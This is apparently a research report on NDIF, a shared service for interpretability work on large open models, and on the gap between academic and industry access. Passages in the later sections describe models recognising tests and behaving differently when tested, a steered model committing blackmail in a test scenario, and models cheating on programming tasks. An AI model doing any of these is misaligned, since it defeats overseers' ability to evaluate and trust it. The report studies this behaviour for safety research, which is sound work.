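Later work suggests that the main finding doesn't depend on very large models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters underuse their depth across several training methods and types of task. The original experiments are also easy to repeat, because NDIF published a notebook in July 2025 that takes users through the original paper's main figures.

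### Tracing a belief through a model

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how a model tracks what different characters in a story believe. Most of the team works at Northeastern, and three of the eight authors also co-wrote the ICLR paper on NDIF.

The researchers wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model must then say what one character believes a container holds. If the character couldn't have known, the correct answer is "unknown". Each experiment used 80 stories, and the researchers analysed only those for which the model answered correctly, so their findings don't explain its mistakes.

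Their main experiments used activation patching on Llama 3 70B Instruct. A simplified pair of stories shows how it worked:

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with coffee | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | Coffee |
| Story B | Carla fills a cup with tea | Bob fills a bottle with water | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | Tea |

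The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model answers after the colon. The researchers ran the model on both stories, copied the activations at the colon from story B's run into story A's, and then ran the remaining layers. They repeated this at every layer.

When they copied the activations after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Story A doesn't mention tea, so the copied activations must have contained the answer itself. If the 80 cases are treated as a random sample, the result would hold for at least 96% of such stories, with 95% confidence.

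When they copied the activations at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". This result is more revealing because beer is the wrong answer to story A and doesn't appear in story B, so the copied activations couldn't have contained the word "beer". If they had contained "tea", the model would have answered "tea", and if they had contained nothing relevant, it would have kept answering "coffee". The best explanation is that they contained a reference to the first drink in the story. That drink is tea in story B, but the later layers resolved the reference in story A, where it is beer.

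So the model first determines which drink to output, then retrieves the word at around layers 52 to 56. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The reference at the colon identifies where the word is stored, so the same reference can lead to a different word in a different prompt.

The copied activations probably didn't just disrupt the model and make it fall back on the only other drink in the story, because random disruption would be unlikely to produce "beer" so consistently, or to switch to "tea" a few layers later. The researchers had also predicted both answers from a short pseudocode algorithm for how the model might solve the task. They scored each experiment by how often the model's answer matched the predicted one, which is a stricter test than checking whether a patch changes the output at all.

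### How the model links Carla to her drink

According to the algorithm, the model labels each character, object and drink as first or second. It copies the character's and object's labels to the matching drink, and copies them again when it reads the question. The question's labels then match those stored with the right drink, and the model retrieves that drink's own label.

This implies that if researchers swap the labels of the characters and objects before the model copies them, both sets of copies change and still match, so the answer should stay the same. But if the researchers also hold the activations at the drinks fixed, only the question's labels change, and the model should choose the wrong drink.

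Both predictions held. With the drinks held fixed, swapping the activations at the characters and objects at layers 20 to 34 switched the answer. Without holding the drinks fixed, the swap had little effect. The second experiment shows that these activations matter a great deal and that the first swap cancelled itself out. The first result alone would normally have suggested that the activations don't matter.

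The model seems to use the same kind of matching when the story also states that one character can see what the other does. Replacing the activations for that sentence at layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did replacing those for the question after layer 31. Between these ranges, only replacing both changed the answer. The researchers aren't sure exactly what information the model retrieves in this step, but they suspect it is the label of the character being watched.

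They also narrowed down which part of the activations carried the labels by training a filter to select a few directions within the list of numbers at a token, then replacing only the information in those directions. For the answer lookback, this gave the same results as replacing the whole list. In a separate set of stories from other researchers, the 70B model stored the information in different directions but appeared to use similar lookbacks, so the mechanism may be general.

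The team ran these experiments on the 70B model using two of its own A100 GPUs, which were just enough to hold the model. It then used NDIF to repeat the patching experiments on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, again with 80 stories per experiment, and found the same mechanism.

The check on the 405B model is less detailed than the original analysis. The team replaced whole activations and, citing computational constraints, didn't look for the directions within them that carried the labels, so the results show only where the information is in the larger model. The 405B model also ran in an 8-bit format, while the 70B model ran in 16-bit.

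The team repeated the analysis on Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, with similar results. It is unclear whether those experiments ran locally, as the paper's reproducibility statement says, or on NDIF, as an appendix says.

### What the 405B model added

In both studies, the researchers used Llama 3.1 405B only as a final check on a pattern they had found in a 70B model. The pattern held in the larger model each time, and the checks revealed no new mechanism.

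Confirmation is still useful because it makes it less likely that the belief mechanism is a quirk of one model. Both results also show that NDIF could run real experiments on the 405B model, which the ICLR paper's timings did not include. But Meta trained both sizes, and Llama 3 and 3.1 are closely related, so a model from a different developer is a better test of whether a mechanism is general, even if it is much smaller. Qwen 2.5 14B provided that test for the lookbacks. In the study of depth, the clearest exception also came from a Qwen model, this one with 32 billion parameters, which ran on the Stanford group's own GPUs.

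The case for studying large models is stronger when small ones can't do the task at all. Prakash and colleagues tested whether models could do their task before choosing which ones to analyse. The table shows some of their results, each an average over ten runs of 100 stories. The first column of results is for stories in which neither character knows what the other does, and the second is for stories that specify who can see whom.

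| Model | Accuracy, characters unaware | Accuracy, visibility specified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 81% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Within the Llama family, size clearly affects performance. The 8B model fails most of the stories that specify visibility, so it would be a poor choice for studying the mechanism that solves them. But Qwen 2.5 14B does nearly as well as Llama 3 70B with a fifth of the parameters, and it fits on one 80 GB GPU even in 32-bit format.

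The team also tried harder stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks. All three models coped when the characters were unaware of each other, but none consistently solved the version that specified visibility, so the 405B model showed no ability that the other two lacked. The researchers then ran the three-character patching experiments only on the 14B model. This extension was important because a label such as "first" is easier to distinguish from "the other one" when there are three drinks.

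Scale matters more to the work of Csordás and colleagues, who asked what additional layers do. The three Llama 3.1 models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, so the 405B model would be the most likely to show a new kind of computation if greater depth led to one. Its second half also had little influence on later tokens. Experiments on the 8B model alone could not have ruled out a change at 126 layers. Still, the researchers present this result in the appendix, and their main argument would stand without it.

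### Whether the research needed NDIF

A study can pass the inclusion test even if it would have been possible without the service. Prakash and colleagues would probably have lacked only the 405B results. They made the original discovery, tested the algorithm and searched for the relevant directions using the 70B model on two local GPUs.

The team might have been able to run even the 405B experiments without NDIF. In the 8-bit format they used, the parameters take about 405 GB, so a typical server with eight 80 GB GPUs, which many universities own, could hold the model with room for activations. But reserving all eight GPUs for an appendix would have been hard to justify, and someone would also have had to split the model across them and adapt the experiments. NDIF probably made the check easy enough to be worth doing.

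The study by Csordás and colleagues used the service more heavily, but it also contains the clearest evidence that much of its work could have run elsewhere. NDIF didn't offer Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at the time, so the group ran that model on four of its own A6000 GPUs, and the experiments took about a day. The base 70B model, which the group ran on NDIF, has the same size and layers, so it would have fit on those GPUs too. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also ran activation patching on the base model on a dedicated machine when they measured NDIF's speed.

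The rest of the paper also required a lot of local computing. By the researchers' own figures, their GPUs did this much work:

| Work on the group's own GPUs | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Linear maps between two Qwen 2.5 models | 80 |
| Four small models trained from scratch | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the Qwen experiments | 8 |
| Fine-tuning a 3B Llama model | about 2 |
| Total | about 106 |

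The fine-tuning used four H200 GPUs with 564 GB of memory in total. That is enough to hold Llama 3.1 405B at 8-bit precision, though the group might not have had the GPUs for long enough. This was a well-equipped laboratory that used NDIF to save time and effort, so its work doesn't show what a group with no GPUs could do.

The time NDIF saved is harder to estimate. The basic layer-skipping test needs one normal pass and 80 altered passes for each of the ten problems, or 810 in total. At 2.37 seconds per pass, the time measured for activation patching on this model, the test would take 32 minutes. The depth scores required far more passes, with at least 8,000 altered passes for the maths set alone, which has 20 problems at each of five levels of difficulty. Those would take more than five hours at the same speed. Running everything locally would probably have added a few days to a project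 that already used 106 GPU-days.

Csordás and colleagues thank NDIF's engineers for helping them with the experimental infrastructure. That help may have mattered as much as the GPUs, and it makes their paper weaker evidence that a new user could do the same work without help.

NDIF can help other people repeat published work, whatever computing resources the original researchers had. Prakash and colleagues point out that anyone without enough computing power can reproduce their 70B and 14B results on NDIF. A reader with a laptop could then check results that the original team produced on two expensive GPUs, provided NDIF still hosts the models.

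A paper would be better evidence that the service was necessary if it came from a group with no suitable GPUs and its main result was about a model that only a few institutions can run. NDIF could easily collect such evidence by asking researchers, when they report a publication, what hardware they had and what they would have done without the service.

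## How far academic access still is from industry laboratories in 2026

Researchers at the companies that train the leading models have three advantages over most academics. They can study larger models, they can study models that nobody outside the company has, and they have much more computing time. NDIF considerably reduces the gap in model size and slightly reduces the gap in computing time, but it doesn't give academics access to the internals of the companies' private models. The remaining gap also depends on whether academics choose to study the large models available to them.

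### Model size

Llama 3.1 405B was among the largest open-weight models in 2024, but developers have since released several that are much larger. The UK AI Security Institute's tool vLLM-Lens has run on DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion parameters), Zhipu AI's GLM-5 (about 745 billion) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion). SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* lists two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Open (816 billion). The largest is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro vs GLM-5.2* (2026), a comparison by DeepInfra, which sells access to the model.

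Kimi K3 is about four times the size of DeepSeek-R1, the largest model on NDIF's June 2026 list. But NDIF also deploys other models on demand, so the practical limit on model size is the 1,128 GB of memory on its machine with eight H200 GPUs. The table shows how much of that memory the parameters alone would take.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Fits on the H200 machine? |
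|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 671 GB | 336 GB | Yes |
| GLM-5 | about 745 billion | 745 GB | 373 GB | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Open | 816 billion | 816 GB | 408 GB | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Yes, but tightly at 8 bits |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1,600 GB | 800 GB | Only at 4 bits |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | No |

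NDIF therefore has enough GPU memory to host most of the leading open models, if its software supports them and its operators are willing to load them. Kimi K3 is too large. At 8 bits it needs 20 H200s, which have 2,820 GB of memory in total, while NDIF's 32 GPUs have only 2,280 GB.

### A finding that appeared only in larger models

Studying a bigger model is worthwhile if it changes the result, as it did in a 2026 study by Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They studied evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, and evaluation gaming, in which it behaves differently as a result. They found evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, but did not find the same in smaller models. A researcher limited to models of up to 70 billion parameters might have concluded that open models do neither.

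Other research makes it less clear that size is the cause. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues tested 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used linear probes to measure how well a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use, and found that this measure followed a power law with model size. Each tenfold increase in size therefore multiplies the result by the same factor, and there is no size at which awareness suddenly begins.

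The two findings are compatible, because the probes measure information inside the model, while Read and colleagues looked for signs of it in behaviour. A small model may carry a weak signal that it is in a test without acting on it. In that case, small models are good enough for studying how the signal arises, but not for studying its effects on behaviour.

Scores also differ between recent open models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness and GLM 5.1 scored 39% in an evaluation by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. It is unclear from those two scores whether size or training made the difference. Bharadwaj, summarising work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that newer open models more often mention that they are being tested. That work includes a comparison of two 32-billion-parameter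 versions of OLMo that differ only in some additional training.

A researcher would need models of several sizes, all trained the same way by one developer, to separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Few developers release such a series up to a trillion parameters. The result from Read and colleagues is therefore good evidence that academics should be able to check their findings on very large models, but weaker evidence that the number of parameters caused the difference.

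### Models that only the companies have

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show what a company can do with its own model. The problem was again evaluation awareness. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, two early versions of the model, on 24 and 26 January. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

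Anthropic could run an experiment of that kind because it had access to the activations. Its researchers used steering to make the model less aware of being tested. They compared the activations for a text that describes a test with those for a text that describes real use, and took the difference as a direction. Adding or subtracting that direction while the model runs should make it act more or less as if it were in a test. In the version of this method in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the change at each layer is

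new activation = old activation + α × c × v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, c is the average size of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength the researcher chooses. If the average size is 50 and α is −0.2, the researcher moves the activation 10 units away from "test".

The experiment needed an unreleased model, its activations for the contrasting texts, and the ability to change activations while the model wrote long answers. NNsight can read and change activations on any model that NDIF hosts, but NDIF can't supply the unreleased model. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no access to the model's internals either. If so, even an invited outside tester could not have run the same experiment.

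The institute's researchers later repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Smith's AI-generated news article, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, they placed the model in a scenario that tempts it to commit blackmail. They steered it with the directions for tests and real use, and also with unrelated directions as controls, such as the difference between putting a book on the top shelf and on the bottom shelf. The book direction changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the direction for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while under steering towards "top shelf" the model mentioned the test more often and did not commit blackmail.

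If that account is accurate, a change in behaviour after steering doesn't prove that awareness of the test was responsible. The researchers still thought Anthropic had probably detected real evaluation gaming. Their replication shows how useful an open model can be for checking a company's methods, but only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can test whether the book direction would have had the same effect on Claude Opus 4.6.

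Access to a model's internals is sometimes not enough. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to study why. They had neither Claude's parameters nor the details of Anthropic's training, so they rebuilt the experiment with open models and open training tasks. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was strong in only some tests and inconsistent across the rest.

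The difference could come from the model, the tasks or the training method. Letting outsiders run NNsight on the finished Claude model would not show which, because they would also need to repeat the training. Academics studying how a behaviour develops lack both the company's model and its training tasks.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models matter less if open ones are nearly as capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and considered it probably the most capable open model at the time. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the gap at four to eight months, based on outside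 data, and found that it had narrowed over two years.

These estimates depend on the tests. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, covers a later comparison by the institute. It found that the gap on cyber tasks was shrinking but was wider on some tests than on narrow tasks. Clark takes this as a sign that open models don't always generalise as well as their scores suggest. He has an interest in that conclusion because Anthropic sells closed models, though the institute made the measurements.

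Both government estimates also compare public releases. A company's researchers work with a model before its release, as Anthropic's did with the January versions of Claude Opus 4.6, so their lead is larger than either estimate.

For NDIF users, the age of the hosted models can add a longer delay than this. In June 2026, DeepSeek-R1 was 17 months old and Llama 3.1 405B was almost two years old. That may not matter for research on how a model retrieves a fact, since the mechanism could well be the same in a newer model, but it probably would for research on evaluation awareness, because newer models mention tests more often. Users could remove most of this added delay by asking NDIF to deploy a recent model, but the gap between open and closed models would remain.

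### Amount of computing

A single patching experiment takes so little computing that a shared server can give an academic nearly everything an industry researcher would have. Larger projects are different. Suppose a researcher wants to patch one layer of Llama 3.1 70B for a million short sentences. In the tests of NDIF's first design, a batch of 32 sentences took 2.37 seconds, so the whole job would take

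(1,000,000 ÷ 32) × 2.37 seconds ≈ 20.6 hours

One such job is feasible overnight if nobody else needs the model. Repeating it at all 80 layers would take 69 days.

Training a feature dictionary is harder still. Activations are difficult to interpret because each number contributes to many concepts at once. A feature dictionary is a small network that learns to rewrite them as a combination of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. For every feature, it needs one set of numbers to detect it and another to write it back. At one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 16,384 numbers per token, a dictionary with a million features has

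2 × 16,384 × 1,000,000 ≈ 32.8 billion parameters

Training the dictionary with the usual software needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 524 GB in total. The H200 machine has only 318 GB left after loading the 405B model in 16-bit format, so the dictionary would not fit beside it.

The training data are another problem. A run on a billion tokens would produce about 33 TB of activations from that layer, and downloading them at 60 MB per second would take more than six days. Computing them also takes time. A forward pass requires roughly two operations per parameter for each token:

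2 × 405 billion × 1 billion = 8.1 × 10²⁰ operations

Eight H200s running at 40% of their maximum speed would need about three days, or half that for a middle layer, because the pass can stop early. Other users would have to wait until the job finished.

If 100 research groups divided a year of the machine's time equally, each would get about 88 hours. That is enough for a very large number of patching experiments, but a single pass over a billion tokens would use most of it. A dictionary with 100,000 features would fit in memory, so academics can still do smaller versions of this work on NDIF, though not routinely, the way a company with its own large clusters can.

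Reproducing a company's training experiments requires even more. NDIF's sessions can train an adapter or a probe, but in the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, models had to attempt programming tasks repeatedly while their parameters changed. NDIF is unsuited to this because it keeps one fixed copy of each model for all users.

### What academics study

The survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ends in 2024, before most researchers could use NDIF, so it can't show whether the service changed the size of the models used in academic work. Some recent papers still use fairly small models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, from August 2026, covers six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 57 times as many parameters as the largest of them. But a few examples aren't a representative sample, and it would be misleading to compare them with the survey's ratio of 10.3,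 which was based on medians.

A repeat of the survey would also need different measures. The first survey counted a model as weak if it scored below 40% on the MMLU exam. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 67% in Meta's own tests in 2024, so almost any paper on a recent small model would now clear that threshold, and the measured gap could disappear even if no one studied a large model.

Parameter counts have also become harder to compare. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, according to SemiAnalysis, so it does about as much computation per token as the largest model in the August 2026 paper but needs far more memory. A new survey should record each model's total parameters and the number used per token, along with where the experiments ran and why the researchers chose the model. Their reasons would show how many researchers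 still use small models because they have to.

### Did shared access remove the main barrier?

Bau argued in 2024 that models above about 100 billion parameters are out of reach of most academics because of the hardware and engineering they require, even though anyone may download them. NDIF removes both obstacles for short experiments on the models it hosts, and two research groups have published results on Llama 3.1 405B from its servers.

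One can accept all of this and still argue that the barrier mattered less by 2026 than in 2024. Researchers can rent GPUs by the hour. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, eight H200s for ten hours cost $240, which many research grants could cover. Better tools have also reduced the engineering work. In a test by its developers, vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, and each model took less than six minutes on a cluster with 16 or 20 H100 GPUs.

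Small models have improved as well. Even in 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggested that models such as Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B could be part of the solution because they offered much of the ability of larger models at a lower cost. They added that these models still performed worse than Llama 3.1 405B. In the belief-tracking study, Qwen 2.5 14B did nearly as well as Llama 3 70B.

This second argument is convincing for a well-funded group that already knows how to run large models, but much less so for a student with no budget or someone who wants to try an idea for ten minutes before deciding whether it is worth $240. Rented machines also start empty, so the researcher pays while hundreds of gigabytes of parameters download. The vLLM-Lens tests show that the software works on very large models, but they ran on a cluster available to a government institute, and most universities would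 still need to find 16 free H100s.

NDIF's advantage is greatest for people with little money or engineering experience, and for quick checks by everyone else. It is smallest for the groups most likely to need Kimi K3 or a billion-token dictionary, because they are also the most likely to outgrow a single machine with eight GPUs.

### The proposal that companies adopt the interface

None of this gives outsiders access to the internals of closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues propose that companies offer the same kind of interface in their own products, without releasing the parameters. In July 2024, Bau had proposed a broader plan in which many providers would use one common standard. Under that plan, the NSF-funded service would be a pilot, and the standard could later support safety audits.

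Bau presents this as an alternative to closed and open models. Outsiders can't examine a closed model, and a company can't withdraw an open one after people start misusing it, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He argues that companies would benefit too, because customers who can inspect and adapt a model will invest more in products that depend on it.

NDIF does not name any company that has adopted the interface, and the models on its home page are all open-weight.

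Companies have reasons to hesitate besides the risk of parameter theft. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues themselves warn that access to a model's internals could help people find and exploit its weaknesses. A company could limit that risk by admitting only approved testers. Apollo would have been an obvious candidate in January 2026, since an interface like NNsight would have let it try steering on the early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo would also have needed more time than the few days before the release.

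The redesign of NNsight has made the proposal harder for companies to accept, because experiments now arrive as Python programs instead of lists of recognised operations. A company would have to either rely on its own isolation to contain an outsider's code running next to its most valuable model, or have an employee review every script first. Employees could review scripts from a few auditors, but this would be far too slow for the open research community that NDIF serves.
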